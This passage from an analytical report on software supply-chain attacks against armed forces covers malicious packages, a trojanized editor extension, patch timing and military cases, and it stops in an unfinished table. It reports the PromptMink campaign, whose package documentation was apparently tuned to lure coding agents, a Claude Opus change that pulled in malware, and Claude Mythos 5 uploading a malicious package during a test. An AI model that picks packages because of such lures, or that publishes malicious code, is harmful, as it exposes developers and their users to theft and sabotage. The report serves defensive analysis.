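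An ordinary settings file can cause the same problem without any error by a model. The security company Koi reported in *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* that three AI code editors, Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity, had inherited a list of recommended extensions that included names nobody had registered in the editors' extension store. An attacker could have registered those names, and developers would have seen the attacker's extensions as recommendations from their own editor.

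### PromptMink: documentation that may have been written for agents

In April 2026 the security firm ReversingLabs reported a campaign that seems to have targeted AI coding agents' judgement directly. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traces the campaign to September 2025 and calls the malware PromptMink.

The attackers published two kinds of package, mostly on npm. The first kind, the bait, offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects, contained no malicious code, and had documentation that praised how well it worked. Most of the bait's dependencies were popular and genuine, but a few were packages of the second kind, which stole secrets. A developer or agent who examined only the bait would have found nothing wrong, because the malware was in a transitive dependency.

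This arrangement also let the attackers keep the bait's reputation when someone detected the malware. On 7 October 2025, npm removed one of the malicious packages. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then updated the bait to use it.

Pezo found two recorded uses of the bait packages, both involving AI. In January 2026, a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, that it had used one of the packages to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a change co-written by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, added the same package to a developer's project for an automated trading agent. The project thus inherited malware that could give the attackers access to its users' wallets.

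Pezo infers from the boastful documentation and these two cases that coding agents "might have been" the real targets. That is a reasonable guess, but two cases cannot show that agents were fooled more often than people were. The record of the February change also does not show whether Claude picked the package or the developer asked for it. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells tools for checking packages, including some for use by AI agents.

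Pezo points out that attackers can test their wording in advance when the target is a coding agent, whereas someone trying to fool a particular engineer may get only one attempt. An attacker can run the same model privately, try different versions of a package's documentation, and publish the one that makes the model choose the package most often. That version should then work against many of the model's users.

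ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributed them to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. The campaign used the group's usual hosting service and similar server addresses, and it showed the group's patience and interest in cryptocurrency. This evidence is suggestive but does not prove who was responsible. Both known users were small cryptocurrency projects, and there is no sign of a military victim. Later versions of the malware also copied whole projects, including source code. At a defence vendor, that could be a greater loss than the passwords.

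### The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, an attacker altered a coding agent's own software. Developers can add Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to an editor as an extension. Cursor, an AI code editor, distributes such extensions through its own marketplace.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training. A few records contained credentials that nobody had removed.

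The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. The attacker then used one of them to place altered copies of the Claude Code extension on the servers that delivered marketplace downloads. Agents read settings files and the output of commands, so records of their work can easily contain secrets. A vendor that stores such records or shares them with another company has to protect them as carefully as its passwords.

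The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only one file differed from the normal version, with 66 lines of malicious code placed before the genuine code. The analysts thought the extension had come from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, but Cursor later established that Open VSX had never held the malicious copy. Comparing Cursor's copy with the one on Open VSX would therefore have revealed the change, and so would a signature from Anthropic, if the editor had checked for one.

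The extension collected details about the computer and its user, added the attacker's login key and tried to open a lasting remote connection. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, the last step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights and the malicious code contained errors. A more careful attacker might have gained access to thousands of developers' workstations and any source code and credentials on them.

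Cursor says the attacker never reached the keys that sign its releases or the separate system it uses to ship its editor. This is the company's account of its own failure, although it hired outside investigators to help. Cursor first reported one affected version of the extension and later reported two.

Here, developers had already chosen a well-known tool from a reputable company, as Trivy's users had, so the attacker did not need to influence an agent's choice of package. Many coding tools also have wide access to a developer's files and commands.

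### The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted development

The Pentagon wants its developers to use these tools, under conditions set out in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (DoW) instruction in force since 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Under the instruction, the department's organisations should use AI to modernise software and deliver it faster, and may use it to automate development.

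When working on the department's proprietary software, staff may use only AI tools that have passed its formal cybersecurity approval. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not use government data to train outside models, and the department must be able to audit how its staff use the tool. Staff may not enter non-public code or documents into other AI services.

The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", so it must pass reviews and security tests that are the same as or similar to those for human-written code. Reviewers must look for vulnerabilities, safety problems and subtle bugs before the code goes into a project. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. In *Pentagon sets procedures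 for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) takes this to mean that staff could face consequences if things go wrong.

The instruction's AI section has no rule about choosing packages, so the general rules for outside components apply. Staff must consider where a component comes from, what it depends on, how securely its developers work and whether an adversary could influence them. For any nontrivial open-source component, they must also examine who can approve changes, and distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by one person or a small group. The system's software bill of materials (SBOM) must list every component, including transitive dependencies.

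These questions would have drawn attention to the lone maintainers of XZ Utils and fast-glob. But people need time to answer them, while an agent can add several packages in an afternoon. The exception for trivial components could also be a weakness, since a reviewer might well have considered arrayref, a tiny utility, trivial.

The rule on human approval may leave another gap. A new package that reads video files might not look critical to security, so nobody would have to approve it separately, yet its code would run with the same permissions as the program that uses it. The department could close this gap by requiring a person to approve each new package before an agent installs it, but it would lose some of the speed it wants.

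The instruction also excludes prototypes funded as research and development until they move into acquisition or operational use. An agent could therefore choose many of a system's packages before these rules apply to that system.

### Whether AI tools make the software safer overall

Debi Ashenden and Daniel Riedel argue that armed forces take a greater risk by avoiding AI tools than by using them. In a Canberra Times article republished by UNSW, an Australian university, they write that agents can examine code continuously and propose repairs far faster than people can. Attackers already use AI to find weaknesses, they say, so a force that relies only on human reviewers will fall behind. They want skilled engineers to stay in control, unlike in "vibe coding", where someone accepts a model's output without testing it.

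Riedel runs an AI software company, and the article offers no measurements. Its argument about finding software flaws is still sound, because AI tools have now found very large numbers of them. The argument is less persuasive for deliberate tampering. Ashenden and Riedel mention controlled experiments in which AI hid backdoors in open-source libraries by imitating ordinary contributions. Someone like Jia Tan, who spent more than two years making such contributions, could use the same tools to work faster or on many projects at once.

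The US Army has a similar concern about the agents it wants to defend its networks. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber work, told companies that vulnerable agents would leave the service more exposed (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). Agents can also publish harmful packages. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

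AI tools could also reduce the need for outside code. Many packages do one small job that a model can now reproduce in a few lines of code, and code the vendor maintains itself has no outside maintainer whose login an attacker could steal. If the projects that inherited arrayref had contained their own versions of its functions, the August attack would not have affected them. But the vendor would have to find and fix the faults in its own version. This works best for small utilities, because few vendors would want to maintain their own replacement for PyTorch or an operating system.

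It is unclear whether developers use the tools this way. An agent that installs a package for every small task would have the opposite effect. The Pentagon also favours reuse, instructing staff to look for existing and open-source software before they develop anything new.

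## Isolated networks and the cost of delaying updates

Many weapons and classified systems run on isolated, or air-gapped, networks, which have no direct connection to the internet. Isolation gives partial protection against attacks like those on Orion and LiteLLM, because it blocks much of what attackers do once their code is running. But somebody still has to bring software into the network, and a tampered update can enter by the same route as a genuine one. The checks along that route also take time, and known flaws remain unpatched until they are finished.

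### How software enters an isolated network

The simplest way to update an isolated network is to carry the update in by hand. An administrator downloads it on a connected computer, scans it for malware and copies it to an approved disc or drive. A second computer at the edge of the isolated network usually scans it again before anyone loads the files. These scans can recognise known malware, but they are no more likely than a signature check to find a new backdoor added before the vendor signed the file.

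Networks that need frequent deliveries may use a one-way link, or data diode. This is typically a fibre-optic cable with only a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so nothing can travel back out. The receiving side can't confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender may have to transmit it several times. A diode is very good at preventing leaks, but it does not stop malicious files from entering the network.

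Developers on an isolated network can't reach PyPI or npm, so administrators often set up an internal mirror with copies of the packages developers need. The mirror is a convenient place to check packages, but it can also keep a malicious one after the public registry has removed it. A mirror that had copied the malicious arrayref release during its 86 minutes online would have kept serving it until somebody inside heard about the attack and deleted it.

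Similarly, an internal update server passes each new release of a finished program to all the machines on the network. Some equipment gets its software from a contractor's maintenance laptop instead. The hypothetical drone detector might never join a network, but a technician would still have to load the monthly update from a laptop or memory card.

### What isolation prevents

Much of the malware in the earlier cases needed a connection to the attackers. On an isolated network, the Orion backdoor would have received no commands, and the false torchtriton package could have collected login keys but not sent them out.

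Attackers also can't correct their mistakes. Their code has to work the first time, on machines they may never have seen, and they may not find out whether it did. Building a copy of the target to practise on can partly overcome this, but most attackers can't afford to.

Isolating a network does not stop malicious code that can run without further instructions. Such code can be set to activate on a certain date, in a certain location or when it detects a particular piece of equipment. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and became public in 2010. The plant's control computers had no direct internet connection, but Stuxnet could reach such machines on USB drives. It began its sabotage only when it found industrial controllers configured like the plant's.

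A backdoor in a model's weights may not need the network either, because its trigger can arrive through a sensor. An adversary could, for example, place the trigger in view of the drone's camera. So far, such backdoors have been demonstrated mostly in the laboratory.

### TrueConf: malware from a government's own update server

TrueConf is a videoconferencing product that an organisation can run on its own server, on a local network without internet access. This makes it attractive to defence institutions, according to Help Net Security's *TrueConf zero-day vulnerability exploited to target government networks*. In early 2026, attackers used one of these servers to send malware to government agencies in a Southeast Asian country. Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026), the original account of the attack, traces it to a flaw in how TrueConf updated itself.

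Each time a user started TrueConf, the program checked the organisation's server for a newer version and offered to download it. TrueConf did not check who had made the file or whether anyone had altered it. An attacker who controlled the server could therefore replace the installer with their own program, and users would see an ordinary update notice.

The compromised server belonged to the government's IT department and handled video calls for dozens of agencies. Check Point Research does not explain how the attackers gained control of it. After replacing the installer, they probably sent their targets a link that opened TrueConf and displayed the update notice. Users who accepted got the new version, so they had no obvious reason for suspicion. The installer also added a harmless disc-image program and a malicious library, which the program loaded when it ran.

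The attackers then typed commands on the infected machines to list the running programs, test the route to the internet, download more tools and set the malware to start again at each login. The researchers did not recover the final piece of malware, but they are highly confident that it was Havoc, an open-source tool for testing network defences that attackers also use. They had seen traffic to a server running Havoc.

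The attackers have been linked to China with only moderate confidence, based on their methods, their use of Alibaba and Tencent hosting, and their choice of victims. TrueConf released a corrected version in March 2026.

All the known victims were government agencies. TrueConf has military customers, but Check Point Research reports no attack on any of them. The infected machines could also reach the attackers' servers on the internet, so the network was not truly isolated. On an isolated network, the attackers would have needed another way to reach the TrueConf server. The altered installer would still have run, but the downloads and the typed commands would have failed.

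The attack still shows a risk of internal update servers. Running its own server made the government less dependent on outsiders, but it also allowed one compromised machine to supply malware to dozens of agencies. A signature check would probably have prevented this. The researchers advise defenders to look for an unsigned update file, which suggests that the attackers did not have TrueConf's signing key.

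### Stanton's warning about deferred maintenance

An armed force could respond to such attacks by accepting fewer updates. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, thinks US forces already update too little. At a conference in Washington on 10 September 2026, he said they had not treated their networks as weapon systems for three decades and had "postponed and deferred" maintenance, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). He wants operators to stop putting off patches and new versions of operating systems.

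Stanton's main reason is that AI has made minor flaws more dangerous. Defenders used to concentrate on the critical ones, but an attacker with AI tools can now combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack. He also said that zero-days, flaws attackers can use before the vendor knows about them, had increased tenfold.

Public figures on actual attacks show a much smaller rise. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Stanton may have meant discovered flaws, whether or not attackers had used them.

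Google's researchers also think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which shows them what the patch fixed. If so, publishing a fix makes a force's machines easier to attack until the force installs it.

### What the 2026 vulnerability figures mean

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching for vulnerabilities.

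VulnCheck also puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) calculates this by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a half-year by the number published in the same half-year. The result is not the proportion of 2026's flaws that attackers have used, because some of the exploited flaws were older. Attackers may also still exploit many of the new ones.

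Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, deliberately does not show exploited vulnerabilities as a percentage of published ones. More organisations can now register vulnerabilities, so the published total would have grown even if programmers and attackers had changed nothing. A falling percentage may therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit soon after publication is more useful than the total number of new flaws to someone deciding how long to delay an update. Garrity found about 200 flaws in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication. That was almost the same as in earlier years, although the total number of new flaws had grown much faster. For the flaws on VulnCheck's exploited list, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, but attacks on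 23% of them had started on or before the day of publication.

A week's delay therefore makes little difference for most flaws, but several months' delay matters a lot, and even a day matters if attackers are already using the flaw. Stanton was complaining about decades of neglect, and a force could meet his demand and still hold each ordinary release for a few days.

### The NSA outage

Fast patching has drawbacks too. On 17 November 2026, NSANet, a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency, went offline. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) quotes the agency as blaming "scheduled routine maintenance" and saying that its most important functions kept working. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence of hostile action in this or several other outages that week.

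Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after organisations patched serious flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. He said this was what had happened at the NSA. AI had recently helped to find the flaws, and an October alert had urged organisations to fix them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

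The Washington Sun reported a similar account, citing three people familiar with private talks. They said the NSA and bank executives had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026) relays this account in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but notes that her outlet had not verified it.

The explanations are compatible, since an agency can install urgent patches during scheduled maintenance. Clayton's explanation is fairly strong evidence because he oversees the intelligence agencies and spoke on the record, although the NSA has not publicly confirmed it. If he is right, a classified network needed the same urgent repair as ordinary websites, and the repair rather than an attack disrupted it.

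The number of patches makes such failures more likely. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Administrators who install that many changes together have less time to test each one and more trouble finding the one that caused a fault.

A failure could be worse on a battlefield. Stanton described an infantryman in contact with the enemy whose radio stops working because an AI agent has changed a setting on the network. A faulty patch could have the same effect.

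### When waiting a week helps

As a hypothetical example, suppose an armed force can install each release immediately or wait seven days. If one release in 1,000 is malicious, and 90% of the malicious ones are exposed within those seven days, waiting lowers the risk of installing a malicious release from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Suppose also that one release in 50 fixes a flaw that has a 5% chance of being used against the system during that week. Waiting adds a risk of 1/50 × 5%, or 0.1%. The total risk is 0.11% with the delay and 0.10% without it, so waiting is slightly worse.

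The answer changes completely with different inputs:

| Invented case | Risk if installed at once | Risk after waiting a week |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Isolated system, where the flaw has a 0.5% chance of use | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Exposed system, where the flaw has a 20% chance of use | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Well-hidden backdoors, with only 10% exposed in the week | 0.10% | 0.19% |
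| Isolated system whose software has no other users, so nobody exposes anything | 0.10% | 0.11% |

With the original figures for malicious releases, waiting helps only if the chance that attackers will use the flaw is below 4.5%. For the average flaw, the chance is probably far lower. Garrity's figures imply that attackers exploited fewer than 1% of new flaws against anyone in the first month, let alone against one particular system in one week. A 5% chance is reasonable for a flaw that attackers are already using against similar systems.

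The assumption that 90% of malicious releases are exposed within a week is probably too optimistic for a military. A seven-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of cPGuard and arrayref, but not those of Orion, XZ Utils or DAEMON Tools. Patient, well-funded attackers are the most likely to target a defence ministry and the best at staying hidden. Some of their backdoors may never have been found, and no estimate can include those.

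Delaying an update also helps only if other people examine the release in the meantime. Thousands of developers and several security firms look at popular Python packages, so someone may well find a problem within days. But the drone detector's monthly update might go to a single army, which would learn nothing by leaving the file untouched for a week. It would have to spend that week testing the file.

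The example unrealistically treats all harm as equal. A backdoor in a targeting system could do far more damage than a break-in through a known flaw in a payroll server, but with a different pair of systems the break-in could be worse. A force would have to weight each risk by the damage it expects, and it will rarely have good estimates of either.

### A separate path for urgent fixes

A single waiting period can't suit both an ordinary monthly release and a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, US civilian agencies must fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and may defer low-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, lists the directive's four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack,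 and how much damage it could do.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. AFCEA reports that some other flaws can wait until the next system upgrade. The directive does not cover the Pentagon, but armed forces could adopt a similar scheme.

They would need to adjust it for isolated networks, which never meet the first criterion. A longer deadline is reasonable against an attacker on the internet, who can't reach the flaw, but riskier if malicious code has already arrived with an update, because unpatched flaws help it spread. NotPetya, for example, spread partly through Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Stanton's point about combining minor flaws is another reason to fix the low-risk ones eventually.

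Attackers can also abuse a fast path by creating a false emergency, as the arrayref attacker did by withdrawing the older versions. Before skipping the usual wait, a force should therefore look for confirmation from outside the vendor's channel, such as an entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It can still install an urgent fix on a few machines first and keep the old version ready to restore if they fail. An isolated network also needs people who can approve and carry in a fix at short notice, because a three-day deadline can't be met if the next approved delivery is a month away.

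## Recorded cases in armed forces and their suppliers

Most of the attacks described so far hit companies or civilian agencies. The SolarWinds backdoor reached Pentagon machines, but the department found no sign that anyone had used it there, and the TrueConf attack has no known military victim. A few public cases are more directly military, involving satellite modems, drone software, soldiers' phones, a naval shipbuilder and a fighter jet's jamming equipment. In most of these, what the attackers did is easier to establish than whether it harmed an armed force.

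### Viasat: modems disabled on the first day of the invasion

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe stopped working. The modems used KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the US company Viasat. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022), a Reuters report, cites government contracts under which KA-SAT provided internet access to Ukrainian military and police units.

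Paulus writes that Russia's GRU hijacked Viasat's update mechanism and sent malware to the modems as an automatic update. Five weeks after the attack, Viasat gave a different account in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). It said the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that gives staff remote access to a network. They then moved to the part of the network that controls the modems and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Viasat found no tampering with the modems' firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process.

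The security firm SentinelOne disagreed with Viasat's report the next day. It had found AcidRain, malware that erases a modem's memory, and thought the attackers had probably delivered it through a supply-chain attack. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, records that Viasat then confirmed the use of the malware but called the finding consistent with its own report. CyberScoop reported that the security scholar Thomas Rid agreed with Viasat about how the malware was delivered, seeing "no supply chain compromise, no modified firmware".

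Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, gave more detail at a conference in August 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, he said the intruders were able to send the malware because they had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* covers the same talk but mentions only a system for communicating with the modems.

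Paulus's description is fair if "hijacked" means that the attackers sent their own file from Viasat's update server. But nobody has shown that they altered a genuine update, as the SolarWinds attackers did. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) cite technical analysis suggesting that the management commands could make a modem run any program, in which case the attackers did not need to alter a genuine update.

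The case therefore fits Paulus's category of abused access better than the category of altered products. Valentino reports in Aerospace America that the VPN belonged to Skylogic, an Italian subcontractor that still ran parts of KA-SAT after Viasat bought the network from Skylogic's parent company. A Ukrainian unit with one of these modems depended on Skylogic's security, probably without knowing it.

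It remains unclear how the attackers got through the VPN. Colaluca said they failed several times before finding a login that worked. They did not use a previously unknown flaw or a default password. Viasat had considered whether an insider helped them.

The malware disabled between 40,000 and 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which stopped disconnected modems from rejoining. They then tried to keep particular modems offline, but Viasat could not determine whose modems these were. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept turning.

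Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack on 10 May 2022, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged the GRU "almost certainly" responsible. The governments did not publish the intelligence behind their conclusions. The public technical evidence is weaker, because SentinelOne had only medium confidence that AcidRain resembled earlier malware linked to the GRU. The timing also suggests Russian responsibility, as the modems failed within hours of the first missile strikes.

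### The dispute over the military effect of the Viasat attack

Three weeks after the attack, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that it had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people took this to mean that Ukrainian commanders had lost contact with their troops.

Zhora later denied that the Viasat hack had a huge impact on Ukrainian military communications. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and could still coordinate after losing their satellite links, which were a backup. Zetter checked her recording of the original press call and found that he had never specifically mentioned military communications.

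Some readers objected that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links or insecure mobile phones once Russia had jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that the mobile networks had stayed up. Zhora also had a reason to play down the damage, since Ukraine was still at war and would not have wanted to reveal a weakness.

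Kerttunen and colleagues conclude from public reports that the attack had limited military effect, and note that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the attack made front-line communications worse. Paulus calls the exact effect unclear, partly because Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was also serving the Ukrainian military. Starlink arrived after the attack, once a Ukrainian minister had asked Musk for help, so it could have shortened the disruption but not prevented it.

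No public source identifies a unit that lost contact or an operation that failed because of the attack. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly and damaged only a consumer part of the network, so any Ukrainian units that lost service were probably using the same modems as households.

### "1001": the servers behind Russia's converted drones

Both sides in Ukraine fly large numbers of consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front makes modified firmware for them, known as "1001". It removes limits on height, distance and no-fly zones, lets a drone fly without GPS, and switches off the signal that detection equipment uses to identify DJI drones.

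The group does not publish the "1001" firmware, because it wants to keep it from civilians and the Ukrainians. The Russian cybersecurity expert Oleg Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that soldiers take their drones to service centres, where staff install the firmware from laptops that the group supplies. These laptops, called terminals, receive new versions from the group's servers. There were more than 400 centres by August 2024.

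In July 2025 attackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The developers said the firmware was intact and called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They still told the centres to disconnect their terminals. They later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

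The main loss was time. The group claimed 100,000 converted drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May. Shakirov calculates from these figures that the centres were converting 500 to 560 drones a day, so a week's pause would have delayed up to about 3,900. The drones were not destroyed, and the centres could convert them later or use other software. The pause seems to have been short, since The Record later wrote that the breach had disabled the system "briefly". The totals are the group's own claims, and at least one Western analyst has called them impossible to verify.

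The developers also had to stop and check their own product, because the attackers might have replaced files on the server. The check covered only one week, and no one outside the group has publicly confirmed it. Shakirov adds that a drone cannot go back to DJI's software once it has "1001", so a backdoored version might have been hard to remove.

Nobody has claimed the attack. Shakirov thinks Ukrainian intelligence is a reasonable guess, partly because Ukraine's military intelligence service said it had carried out a similar attack in February 2024. That attack hit COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which supplies software for drone controllers. Kyiv Post relayed what appears to be the same claim, reporting that the Russians had lost access to their drones. Shakirov describes a milder result, in which users could not update their controllers through the project's servers.

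It is unclear why attackers with this much access to the "1001" servers announced themselves instead of trying to plant a backdoor. They may have been unable to alter the firmware convincingly, or may have preferred quick disruption to a slow, uncertain operation.

### Altered copies of soldiers' apps

A Ukrainian artillery officer, Yaroslav Sherstuk, wrote an Android app that helped crews aim the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer. He said it cut aiming time from minutes to under 15 seconds and had more than 9,000 users among artillery personnel. In December 2016, CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* reported that someone had been using Ukrainian military forums since late 2014 to spread a copy with hidden spyware. The spyware could collect a phone's messages and approximate location. CrowdStrike attributed the spyware to Fancy Bear, a group it links to the GRU, because it knew of no one else who used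 that malware.

CrowdStrike also suggested that the Russians had used the app to find and destroy Ukrainian guns. It cited reports that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s, a higher share than of any other artillery piece. The figure came from a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea who used data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank. IISS disowned CrowdStrike's use of its data, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied both the losses and the hacking.

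In March 2017 CrowdStrike lowered the figure to between 15% and 20% of the pre-war stock, excluding a naval battalion in Crimea that Russia had captured whole. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) found that the company had also deleted a sentence saying that the infected app might have contributed to the losses. CrowdStrike stood by its finding that Fancy Bear had put malware in the app.

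The sample of the altered app is good evidence that someone tried to spy on Ukrainian gunners. CrowdStrike did not establish how many soldiers installed the app or whether the Russians ever fired on a location it had sent. Even the original loss figure could not have shown that the app led to strikes, because artillery crews can give away their positions in many other ways, including by firing.

A similar trick targeted Russian soldiers in 2025. Many of them use Alpine Quest, a mapping app for hikers and hunters that works without an internet connection. The Russian antivirus company Doctor Web found spyware in a copy of an older version (*Android spyware trojan targets Russian military personnel who use Alpine Quest*, 2025). The attackers set up a fake Telegram channel for the app and offered the copy as a free edition of the paid version. They later distributed the same file through the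 channel as an "update".

The altered Alpine Quest worked normally, but every time it started, it sent the attackers the phone's location, contacts and a list of its files. It could also download extra modules to steal files. Doctor Web thinks the attackers mainly wanted documents that soldiers had sent through messaging apps, and Alpine Quest's record of where the phone had been. The company did not say who was responsible or how many phones were infected.

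These cases are weaker examples of supply-chain attacks than a vendor compromise would be. Nobody has shown that the attackers broke into Sherstuk's computer or those of Alpine Quest's developers, and a soldier who got either app from its real developer would not have received the spyware. In the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, the backdoor came from the vendor itself.

Soldiers may not always be able to tell the difference, though. CrowdStrike found no sign that the artillery app had ever been in the official Android store, so its users were already used to getting it through informal channels. When an armed force lets its troops share useful software this way, a false copy looks normal.

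### Cloud Hopper and the largest US military shipbuilder

Cloud Hopper was a Chinese espionage campaign in the 2010s. The attackers broke into technology service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses, and used the providers' access to reach their customers. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but did not name the victims.

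The following June, Reuters reporters Stubbs, Menn and Bing named eight service providers in all, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu. More than a dozen of the providers' clients had also been victims, including Huntington Ingalls Industries, the largest US military shipbuilder.

In early 2017, HPE's analysts saw systems at a subsidiary of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls connecting to a server controlled by the Chinese group APT10, according to a Reuters report summarised by C4ISRNET (2019). Executives worried that the hackers might have reached data from the Newport News shipyard, which builds nuclear-powered submarines. Reuters relied largely on unnamed sources and could not establish whether the hackers had stolen anything.

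The company denied the report. It told C4ISRNET that there had been "no breach of information" from Newport News, that the yard's systems had not connected to such a server, and that the yard had never used the service providers in question. The denial is narrower than it may seem, because the company's answers were mostly about the yard, and Reuters had described connections from a subsidiary without identifying it as the shipyard.

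Paulus lists the case as industrial espionage and writes that Chinese operatives gained access to the shipbuilder's systems. The public evidence makes this plausible but does not confirm that any submarine data was stolen. The route is better established because the campaign affected many other clients of the same providers. Like the Viasat attack, it was a case of abused access.

### The F-16 jamming updates: dependence without an attack

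Ukraine's F-16 fighters carry a pod that jams enemy radar. The pod recognises each radar by comparing its signal with a stored library, which specialists have to update whenever the Russians change their radars. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in 19FortyFive's *Trump May Be Marginalizing the Utility of Ukraine’s F-16s* called this a "cat and mouse" game. The updates use Russian signals that the aircraft record in combat.

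The US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron does this work. Captain Benjamin Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum* describes how the squadron prepared the first version in 2024. The United States no longer had this model of the system, so the squadron relied on Danish and Norwegian data and sent staff to an allied country's laboratory to develop and test the new file.

On 3 March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) relays a Forbes report that the suspension included support for the jammers on Ukraine's F-16s. CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?* dates the end of the suspension to 11 March.

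The aircraft could still fly and their existing libraries still worked, but the libraries could become outdated as the Russians changed their radars. Paulus thinks the jets would presumably have stayed on the ground if the updates had stopped for good, because at the time only the US Air Force could supply them. The allies who had helped to prepare the first version might have taken over part of the work, but probably not quickly. There is no public evidence that the eight-day pause grounded any aircraft or led to a loss.

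This case involved no break-in, and every file was genuine. Signature checks and malware scans can't protect a customer whose supplier decides to stop supplying it. Ukraine still depends on suppliers in this way. In May 2025 the US government approved a possible $310.5 million sale of F-16 support, and *Ukraine* (2025), a notice from the Pentagon's arms-sales agency, DSCA, lists software delivery and support as part of it.

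### How the cases compare

| Case | Route | Effect | Attribution | Strength of evidence | AI component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
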